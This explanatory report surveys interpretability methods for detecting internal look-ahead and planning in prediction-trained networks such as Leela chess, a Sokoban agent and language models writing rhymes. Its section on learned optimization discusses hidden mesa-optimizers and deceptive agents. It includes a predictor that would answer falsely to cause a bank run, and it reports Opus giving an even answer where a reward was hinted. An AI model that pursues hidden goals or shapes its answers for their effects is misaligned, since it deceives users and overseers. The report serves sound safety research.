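# Detecting internal search and planning in neural networks trained to predict

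## What is the difference between predicting, looking ahead, searching and optimizing?

A neural network trained to predict takes an input, such as a chess position or the start of a sentence, and returns probabilities for what comes next. Some of these networks internally compute later moves or words before producing an output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have developed methods for detecting such computation, mostly in game-playing systems and language models. They need these methods because very different internal processes can produce the same output.

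A chess position from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows why an observer can't tell from a network's move alone whether it looked ahead. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Suppose two networks both choose the knight move. One has learned in training that a knight sacrifice beside a hemmed-in king tends to win when a rook has a clear path to that side of the board, and it relies on that pattern. The other computes the capture and the rook move, and gives the knight move a high probability because it leads to checkmate. The two networks might even give the move the same probability.

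Testing a network on unfamiliar positions gives some evidence of whether it computes replies or relies on learned patterns. Patterns learned from ordinary chess should fail more often when the set-up changes, while a program that computes replies should play about as well as before. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes such a test on a network trained only to imitate moves. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and in Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns, the network adapted its strategy only partly, and programs with explicit search did better. Against human players online, though, it played Chess960 almost as well as standard chess. Such results are hard to interpret because learned patterns can generalize further than expected, and a network that does compute replies may do so too weakly to handle an unfamiliar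 position.

Similar outputs from language models can come from different processes. When asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and Google's small model Gemma-2-2B wrote one ending in "habit". Earlier work had found the candidate rhymes active inside Claude before it began the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" at that point changed the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) looked for similar evidence of planning in Gemma and found none by its criteria. Its working hypothesis is that Gemma improvises and settles on the rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

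### Inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to its output, so they differ from position to position. The network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

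Jenner and colleagues studied a network with 109 million weights and 15 layers from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a separate search program. They left out the search program and kept only the policy network, the part that maps a position directly to move probabilities. Anything this network computes about future moves therefore has to happen within one forward pass.

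Leela's network is a transformer, like most current language models. A transformer divides its input into parts and keeps a separate list of activations for each. These parts are tokens (words or fragments of words) in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. The parts exchange information through attention. For each square, the network computes how much weight to give every other square, then adds their information, weighted accordingly, to that square's activations. Something computed at h4 can therefore change the activations at g6. Information can flow between any two squares in Leela, whereas a token in a typical language model can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

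Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to improve a score. In prediction training, every input comes with a target answer. If the target is the knight move and the network gives it probability p, the usual penalty, or loss, is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5, about 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 1. Language models learn this way from existing text, and Leela's policy network learned this way from the output of an earlier model's search.

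In reinforcement learning, a network acts, its actions affect what it encounters next, and it receives rewards based on the outcome instead of being given the correct answer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained this way to play the puzzle Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and cannot pull a box back. The network lost 0.01 points for every step, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, and gained 10 for finishing the level.

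A network can be trained first to predict and then by reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a Leela network that had learned to match how often a tree search visited each move. About two thousand steps of reinforcement learning on games against itself raised the share of 100,000 puzzles it solved in a single forward pass from 93.9% to 94.9%. They added this training partly because the network had learned from games played with search, but reaches different positions when it plays without search. Pure prediction training on a fixed set of examples always has this limitation, because the network's outputs don't affect what it learns from. Reinforcement learning lets the outputs affect the training data, and favours outputs directly for their effects.

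### From rules of thumb to plans

The simplest way to choose a move is by a heuristic, a rule that maps features of the present input to an output without computing future steps. In chess programs it often takes the form that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives for the scoring of a position s:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

Each f is a feature, such as the balance of pieces or the safety of the king, and each c sets how much that feature counts. A network may learn far richer heuristics, with features nobody has written down, but they are still heuristics as long as they depend only on the current position. Plaat points out that such static scores miss captures and other tactics. In the example, a piece count just after the pawn takes on g6 would show that White has lost a knight for nothing, even though White mates on the next move.

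Look-ahead means computing future steps and using them to choose the present output. A single sequence of moves is enough, such as knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 mate. Suppose a network's activations encode the rook move, but the network would play the knight move just as confidently with that information removed. The network has then predicted a later move but isn't looking ahead, because the prediction doesn't affect its choice.

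Search is look-ahead that generates several candidate lines and compares them. Plaat illustrates it with a small tree in which a player can make move A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to A leave the player with scores of 6, 1 and 2, those to B with 3, 4 and 2, and those to C with 1, 6 and 5. The opponent will pick the lowest score each time, so A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. The player should therefore choose B, even though A and C could each lead to a 6. This method, which alternates between the player's best move and the reply that is worst for the player, is called minimax. If every position has w moves, a tree of depth d has w to the power d end points, so chess programs stop at some depth and score the positions there with a heuristic. Search and heuristics therefore usually occur together, and finding many heuristics inside a network doesn't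 rule out search.

Planning means forming candidate sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences and acting on the result. In Sokoban, the shorter route to a target may leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. A player who mentally traces that route, sees that the box would get stuck and takes a longer route instead has planned. Planning overlaps with search, and a chess engine does both, but search can cover any kind of candidate, such as possible rhymes, while planning concerns an agent's own actions and their consequences.

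Bush and colleagues needed a version of this definition that they could test. In reinforcement learning, planning usually refers to programs that consult an explicit model of their environment, as DeepMind's MuZero does when it runs a tree search over a learned model of the game. A network without such a model could never plan by that standard, whatever went on inside it. They dropped the requirement and kept three conditions:

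- the agent forms plans, which they take to be sequences of potential future actions;
- it evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does when it acts.

A network that goes straight from board to action forms no plans. One that lays out a route but never abandons a bad one gives no evidence of evaluating it. If researchers can read a route from the activations but the route has no effect on the next move, the network does not meet the last condition. Bush and colleagues argue that the definitions of planning in classical AI and neuroscience are much the same. Their own definition is permissive because the agent may predict consequences by any method, so a learned association between a kind of route and failure might qualify. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a definition that applies to networks whose inner workings nobody designed.

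### Optimizers inside networks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called the mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well. The two may therefore differ, and can favor different outputs on inputs unlike the training data.

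We can't tell whether a system is an optimizer just from what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and its designer searched for a shape that would do this, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most image classifiers don't perform a search either.

A hidden optimizer is a process inside a predictor that selects outputs for their effects, toward an objective nobody specified. Suppose someone asks a predictor whether a bank will fail, and publishing a "yes" would start a run on the bank. An honest predictor would give its best estimate, but a hidden optimizer might answer "yes" because that answer would cause the failure. A chess network that compares lines of play and picks the one that wins could count as a mesa-optimizer, but it isn't hidden in this sense because its makers intended it to win.

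Why would training produce a mesa-optimizer at all? Hubinger and colleagues start from the variety of situations a network has to handle. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidates. Let training have P bits to spend across N situations that each need a different response, and let it cost f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching by itself. Each situation then receives

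(P − f(x))/N + x

because training has to spread its remaining effort over all N situations, while the network can direct its own search at the one in front of it. Take some invented numbers: P = 1,000, x = 10 and f(x) = 500. With 10 situations, tuned responses alone provide 100 bits each and the searching network only 60. With 1,000 situations, tuning provides 1 bit and the searching network 10.5. The balance tips at 50.

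Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that each situation needs a wholly separate response clearly favours search. In chess, however, a pattern learned in one position often carries over to thousands of others.

Their other main argument, about compression, is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can have a shorter description than the list of turns for one long maze. Training on a single maze could therefore, in principle, produce a solver for all mazes. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a few rules are enough for perfect play without search.

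### Why prediction can lead to planning

The loss −log p measures only how well the network predicts, so any pressure toward planning comes from the data. If a planner chose the moves in the training set, a network that predicts them correctly in new positions has to reach the same choices as the planner. It might do so by recalling stored answers, by using heuristics, or by repeating some of the planner's own computation. In hard positions, repeating that computation may be the most efficient way to predict correctly.

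Playing chess well takes more than stored answers. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 15.3 billion move scores from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, to predict the scores it assigns to possible moves. Their largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position in the training data, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players online. They take this to suggest that training distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into the network. But the result equally supports the weaker claim that the network approximates the algorithm's output, which it could do by searching internally or by using an enormous number of good heuristics. Stockfish itself solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and either mechanism could explain why the network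 solved fewer.

People plan what they write, too. A poet who has already settled on "rabbit" chooses the earlier words of the line to lead up to it, so a model that first works out the likely rhyme can predict those words better. Hubinger and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that predicting people might require a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives. A system that can reason about other optimizers might also reuse the same mechanisms to optimize for goals of its own.

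There are also reasons to expect less internal search. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on computing time to favour heuristics worked out during training, and they think most of the optimizing will probably happen in training when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it. Look-ahead may also help a network little in easy cases. Jenner and colleagues looked for it in Leela using puzzles that a weaker network fails, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Researchers therefore have to examine a given network to find out whether look-ahead is worth the computation for it.

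The answer matters whenever people are asked to trust a predictor because it has no goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the idea that a language model is just a predictive model, rather than, say, a deceptive agent, as an assumption that needs its own defence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a Scientist AI that depends on a similar distinction, between predicting what agents do and being an agent. If accurate prediction can bring planning into the predictor, an objective that rewards only accuracy is not enough to show whether the trained network only predicts agents or is one itself.

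## How do researchers test whether a network plans internally?

A network's behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. A network that plans should do better with more computing time, because it can follow lines of play further before it acts. The Sokoban network can repeat its internal computation before each move, and it plays better when it does. Networks of its type also outperform MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero has a built-in planner. Bush and colleagues treat this evidence as only a partial answer, because complex heuristics might produce the same behaviour. For example, a network that passes information from each square to its neighbours may need several rounds before a blocked corridor on one side of the board affects a decision on the other, so it could benefit from extra time without planning.

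### Reading information with probes

Probes look for the plan itself. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one place, and label each recording with the fact they are looking for, such as the direction in which a box will later leave a certain square. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, without changing the network. A linear probe has the form

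p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and W has one row of weights for each possible answer. Multiplying each row by h and adding the offsets b gives one score per answer, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The smallest probes that Bush and colleagues used take the 32 activations at one square and choose among five answers (up, down, left, right and never), so W has only 160 weights. A classifier this small can extract information that the activations already encode in a simple form, but it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

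Even so, a high score might come more from the probe or the input than from anything the network has learned. Two baselines help rule this out. The first is a randomly initialized network. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that compares pairs of squares to predict where the player's following move would land. It was right 92% of the time on Leela's activations and 15% of the time on those of a copy with random weights, so most of its accuracy must have come from Leela's training.

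The second baseline is the raw input. If a probe could predict a box's route almost as well from the board as from the activations, the network might not have computed the route at all. Bush and colleagues trained probes on both, and those using activations did far better.

In their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also recommend training the probe on random labels. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones is probably flexible enough to fit almost anything. They prefer simple probes because these are less able to fit random labels. A low score is also hard to interpret, since the network may contain the information in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

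### Why readable information may not be used

Suppose a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that a probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although the task requires no planning. The model only has to add 2 to the last number. A probe can learn to answer "12" from activations that encode "6", whether or not the model has computed anything beyond 8.

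Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe can predict a model's later output even when there is little other evidence of planning. They gave language models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four animals the model would name, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Earlier researchers had taken this kind of result as evidence of planning. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal didn't suggest a plan either, since a phrase like "small, curious" suits many animals besides a fox.

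A probe can find information that later layers never use, or that merely correlates with what the network does use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) report this mismatch between what a probe finds and what the model uses for rhymes in all but one of the language models they tested. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network.

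### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers run the network on an original input and on an altered one. They then rerun it on the original input, overwriting one or more activations with their values from the altered run and letting the network compute the rest as usual. If the output changes a lot, it depended on information that the overwritten activations carried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes patching in the other direction, where researchers copy an activation from the original run into the altered one and see whether the original answer comes back.

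Jenner and colleagues measured such changes in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). One of their patches lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size divides the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^1.88, or about 6.6. It takes a move's probability from 50% to about 13% and from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%. The scale makes effects comparable across positions, but a large drop doesn't always mean that the network would play a different move.

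Patching only detects what differs between the two runs, so the altered input determines which mechanism it can reveal. In the earlier example of the knight sacrifice on g6, removing the white rook changes the balance of pieces along with the checkmate, so a large effect could come from a simple piece count. A small change that lets Black escape the mate should barely affect most simple heuristics, but a network that computes the rook move should respond to it.

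Jenner and colleagues automated the search for such changes. They generated many small random alterations of each position and kept those that strongly affected Leela's top move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of the network. This directs patching toward whatever Leela does that the weaker network doesn't. That could be look-ahead or a sophisticated heuristic that the weaker network never learned, so the location of the effects matters as well as their size.

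Patching can also trigger computations that the network never performs on ordinary inputs, because a value from one run may not fit with the rest of another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a non-trivial share of large patching effects arise this way. The interpretability library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a check based on that paper. It flags patched activations far outside their normal range and warns researchers when these also have a large effect on the output.

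Researchers can also conclude too much from a patch that has no effect. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui patched individual attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. Patching any single head had no measurable effect on the rhyme, but when they patched five at once, the model switched to the other rhyme in 46% of its attempts.

### Ablation

Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. Researchers set part of the computation to zero or a neutral value and measure what the network can no longer do. This doesn't require an altered input, but researchers learn less about which information mattered because they remove everything that part carried.

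Researchers can test whether a network uses information about future moves by disabling the one connection thought to carry it and comparing the effect with that of disabling others. Jenner and colleagues zeroed a single attention weight in the chess model Leela, the one that passes information from the landing square of the player's following move to that of the immediate move. Zeroing the 4,095 other weights in the same attention head all at once had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the head can't explain the result.

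Researchers can also ablate just the information that a probe has found. If w is the direction in which a probe reads some property from the activations h, they replace h with

h′ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w

Removing the part of h = (3, 4) that lies along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the network then performs worse, it was probably using the property that w represents. Barez and colleagues warn that the removal can be imperfect, leaving some of the information behind or damaging other information. If performance stays the same, the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer.

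Zero can be an abnormal value, so almost any ablation can be expected to reduce performance somewhat. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this by intervening on randomly chosen parts of the computation. Zeroing these parts occasionally made the model worse, but amplifying them did not make it better. An improvement in performance after an intervention is therefore harder to explain as accidental damage.

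According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the evidence is strongest when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and all three results hold on new examples.

### Steering

In steering, researchers choose the change themselves. They add a direction v to the activations, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often find a steering vector by averaging the model's activations over examples of one behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of another. If the vector represents a planned word, adding it to the model's activations should make the model write that word later.

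A language model can represent a future word without planning for it, so Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The representation must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" later. But the model can choose "is" without knowing the capital's name, so the example fails the second condition.

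Steering can test the second condition. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, a model continued a children's story with a girl seeing a cat and starting to follow it. When they steered the model toward the word "night", it wrote that the girl "saw a cat in the night", adding "in the" to prepare for the new word. When they steered too strongly, models sometimes inserted the target word into sentences where it didn't belong.

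A successful intervention shows that the chosen direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses this direction when nobody intervenes. Barez and colleagues note that one intervention can affect several features at once or work through an unintended route, and that a direction found on one kind of input may fail on another.

### Circuit tracing with transcoders

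The interventions described so far show that a part of the network affects its output, but not how. Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between the two. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has an MLP, which transforms the activations at each token separately. An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because many are active at once and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

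A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using a much longer list of numbers, called features:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

MLP output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the input to the MLP, z is the list of features, and f typically sets negative values to zero. Training penalizes both output errors and active features, so nearly all features are zero on any one input. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

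To trace a circuit on a single input, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and add a correction for each transcoder's error, so that the output stays the same. They also hold the attention weights fixed. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature or an output word is then proportional to its activation, and they can calculate it exactly. They use these effects to build a graph of influences from the input to the output, then remove the weakest links.

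Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Hanna and Ameisen traced this to features for "accountant", which activate other features that promote "an". To test this explanation, they set such features to zero, which made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where a model had wrongly preferred "a". The effect became much weaker when they froze all the other features, so it depends largely on intermediate steps, and a direct association between the planned noun and "an" can't fully explain it.

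A trace like this is more specific than patching, but it covers only one input at a time. Because attention is held fixed, the trace can't show why the model attended to a particular word. An important step may also be hidden in the correction terms. In a similar task with numbers, Hanna and Ameisen found features for 1 more often than for larger numbers, and could not tell whether this reflected the model or a gap in the transcoders. Training transcoders also takes a lot of compute, which Ma and Rui liken to that of a second training run.

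### Reading the algorithm from the weights

All of these tests depend on which inputs researchers choose. Researchers can also recover an algorithm from the network's weights, which are the same for every input, and use it to predict what the network will do in situations nobody has tried. For example, the Sokoban network updates each square using the activations of its neighbours. Suppose one activation means "a box will leave this square to the right", and a positive weight passes it from each square to the next one on the right. Each round of computation would then extend a planned route by one square, and a researcher could see this in the weights without running the network on any level.

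A detailed account of the network's algorithm would be the strongest evidence of planning because it would show how the network builds and compares plans, as well as where it stores them. It is also the hardest evidence to get. Researchers have found an understandable algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths through trees, but Jenner and colleagues expect an equally detailed account of the chess network Leela to be much more difficult. Leela has an extra component that adjusts its attention using the whole board, which makes it much harder to tell why one square attends to another.

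Any explanation of a large network that is simple enough to read leaves out many of the network's weights, and some of these may matter. Researchers can check this by replacing the part of the network they have explained with their simplified algorithm and seeing whether the network still behaves the same way. Even if it does, they learn little about the parts they didn't study.

### Turning activations into text

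Probes and steering require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A group of tools from 2026 instead produces readable descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method, which uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a short text about them. The second receives only this text and tries to reconstruct the original activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the trained pair recovers 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

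When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of the "grab it" couplet, the text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. But the team had started training with summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be thinking about as it predicted the next words. Text produced this way may routinely mention likely endings, so the mention of a rabbit is weaker evidence of planning than it seems.

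The team therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts, and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", steering might simply have promoted that word. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, a prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered accordingly, odd answers became much more common.

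Researchers also compared the descriptions with results from other tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 anyway. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Circuit tracing supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Opus read the problem.

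But individual claims in these texts are often false. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history may name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

Good reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related tool whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a description separately.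 Even then, a claim can be true of an activation that the network never uses.

Tests with known answers are more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, then checked whether the autoencoder's text had revealed the mark's influence. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and scores on some other tests fell even as reconstruction kept improving.

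Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that such texts were no better than the ordinary transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. This seriously limits their use in research on planning, which has to establish whether the present output would differ if the model expected a different future.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of the words an activation makes the model more likely to write now or later. The lens estimates these effects by averaging over a thousand prompts. It needs no second model to compose an explanation, but it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network.

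For now, these texts and word lists are most useful for suggesting what to test. Bush and colleagues combined several methods to test their three conditions for planning. They used probes to find plans, watched the plans change during computation to see whether the network evaluated them, and intervened to check that the plans affected its moves.

| Test | What a positive result supports | Main way to be misled |
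|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Extra computation helps the network | Heuristics can benefit from it too |
| Probe | The activations contain the information | The network may not use it |
| Activation patching | The output depends on something that differs between the two inputs | The inputs differ in too many ways, or the patched values are abnormal |
| Ablation | The output depends on the removed part | General damage looks like dependence, and backup routes hide it |
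| Steering | A direction can change the output and the steps before it | The push may work through a route the network doesn't normally use |
| Circuit tracing | Particular features lead to the output on this input | Features may be missing or mislabelled |
| Reading the weights | The network carries out a specific algorithm | The simplified account may omit weights that matter |
| Activations turned into text | A hypothesis is worth testing | Fluent descriptions can be false |

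## What evidence showed look-ahead in the Leela chess network?

Jenner and colleagues applied activation patching, ablation and probing to the same chess positions. In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Erik Jenner told Filan (2024) that probing alone can't show that Leela uses what the probe finds, and that connecting the patching and ablation results with look-ahead takes some interpretation. The case for look-ahead therefore depends on how well the results from all three methods fit together.

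### A network trained to predict a search

Leela's policy network learned from games that the full chess engine played against itself. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the engine chooses its moves. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each position s on the way down the tree, it follows the move a with the highest value of

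Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, N(s,a) is how often the search has tried it, and Q(s,a) is the average result of the positions found beyond it. The sum counts the visits to all moves from s, and c sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried moves. When the search reaches a new position, the network's second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search then updates Q for every move along the path.

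A knight sacrifice may start with a low P because giving up a knight is usually bad. Once the search has gone through the capture and found the checkmate behind it, Q rises and most later visits go to the sacrifice. The policy network's training target is each move's share of the visits:

π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b)

loss = −Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

If 600 of 800 visits went to the knight move, for example, the network is trained to give that move a probability of 75%. Leela therefore learns to predict the output of a planner. The target doesn't include the search tree that produced these shares, so training may favour look-ahead but doesn't require it. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier model's searches instead of its own, which they consider a similar objective.

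They report 109 million weights for this network, while Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, and each of the 64 squares has 768 activations. For every square, the input gives the piece on it and a list of the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. Leela therefore doesn't have to learn from scratch that a rook move connects d4 and h4.

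At its output, the network scores every pair of squares, using only the final activations at the square where a move starts and the square where it lands. A softmax over the legal moves turns these scores into probabilities. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that if the network stores information about its present move on the squares involved, it might store information about future moves in the same way.

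The network plays well enough to make look-ahead plausible. A bot that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than this one, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. That is far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

Leela normally also receives the seven positions before the current one, which would make it hard to create altered boards with a consistent history. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same without the earlier positions. Its playing strength didn't change.

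### Positions that a weaker network gets wrong

Even a strong human player can choose many moves without calculating. To find positions where calculation probably matters, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle comes with a principal variation and has only one winning move at each of the player's turns. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so in the puzzle from the start of this report, White's knight move to g6 is the first move and the rook move to h4 is the third.

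They filtered the puzzles with Little Demon 2, a chess network with only 390,000 weights. If it gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, they discarded the puzzle, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also required Leela to give each of the player's moves at least 50%, so that they could look for the correct continuation inside the network. If Leela failed a puzzle, it could be following any of many wrong continuations. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because without an obvious reply nobody could predict the third move.

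About 22,500 puzzles passed the filters, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the cut-offs after looking at a few puzzles and didn't tune them on the results of their experiments. But the filtering made a large difference. Jenner recalls in an online post about the study that early experiments on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. The mechanisms also seemed much less common in random positions, although the team didn't measure this systematically. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, and the study provides little evidence about those decisions.

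The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually capturing the piece that just moved there.

A program also used Little Demon to choose the altered board for each puzzle. It generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but lowered Little Demon's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. A drop of 0.2 would reduce a 10% probability to about 8%. The program rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, such as putting the opponent's queen where the player could capture it, because the original move would then look worse only in comparison with a better one. Of the remaining candidates,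 it picked the one that changed Little Demon's move probabilities least.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king on h8. A piece on h6 would shield the king from the rook, so the sacrifice would no longer lead to mate.

### The landing square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect was h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle of the network and g6 near the end.

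The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising. The two boards differ only at h6, so any difference in the early layers must start there, and the network computes the knight move's final score partly from the activations at g6. Neither reason applies to h4, where the rook would land two moves later.

The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, as noted earlier. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. These maxima averaged 0.55. A drop of 0.55 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 37%, compared with 13% for a drop of 1.88. The comparison is demanding because it uses the most influential of about 61 other squares in each puzzle. The third move's square is therefore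 unlikely to stand out merely because it lies in a busy part of the board.

The effects vary a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan that they are often large where they occur, with small interventions cutting a move's probability from 50 or 60% to around 10%. But some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. The team inspected some of these by hand and often found a reasonable explanation, though Jenner accepted that this might not convince readers.

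Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply has little effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's. This is harder to explain, because a player who looks ahead has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move any worse. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) also found no strong direct effect, although probes could find information about the opponent's moves in the activations. The network may use this information in a way that patching a single square doesn't reveal.

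It is also unclear why landing squares matter so much more than starting squares such as d4, since the network needs both to score a move.

### Attention heads that connect present and future moves

If information about the rook move is stored at h4, it has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. To find the connection, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

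A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this is the connection from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information backward in time, because the rook move comes later in the game, though within the network the information passes from one square to another.

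They then set this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights that the network computes for a position. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head's layer also fits the patching results, in which the third move's landing square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's landing square matters most after layer 12.

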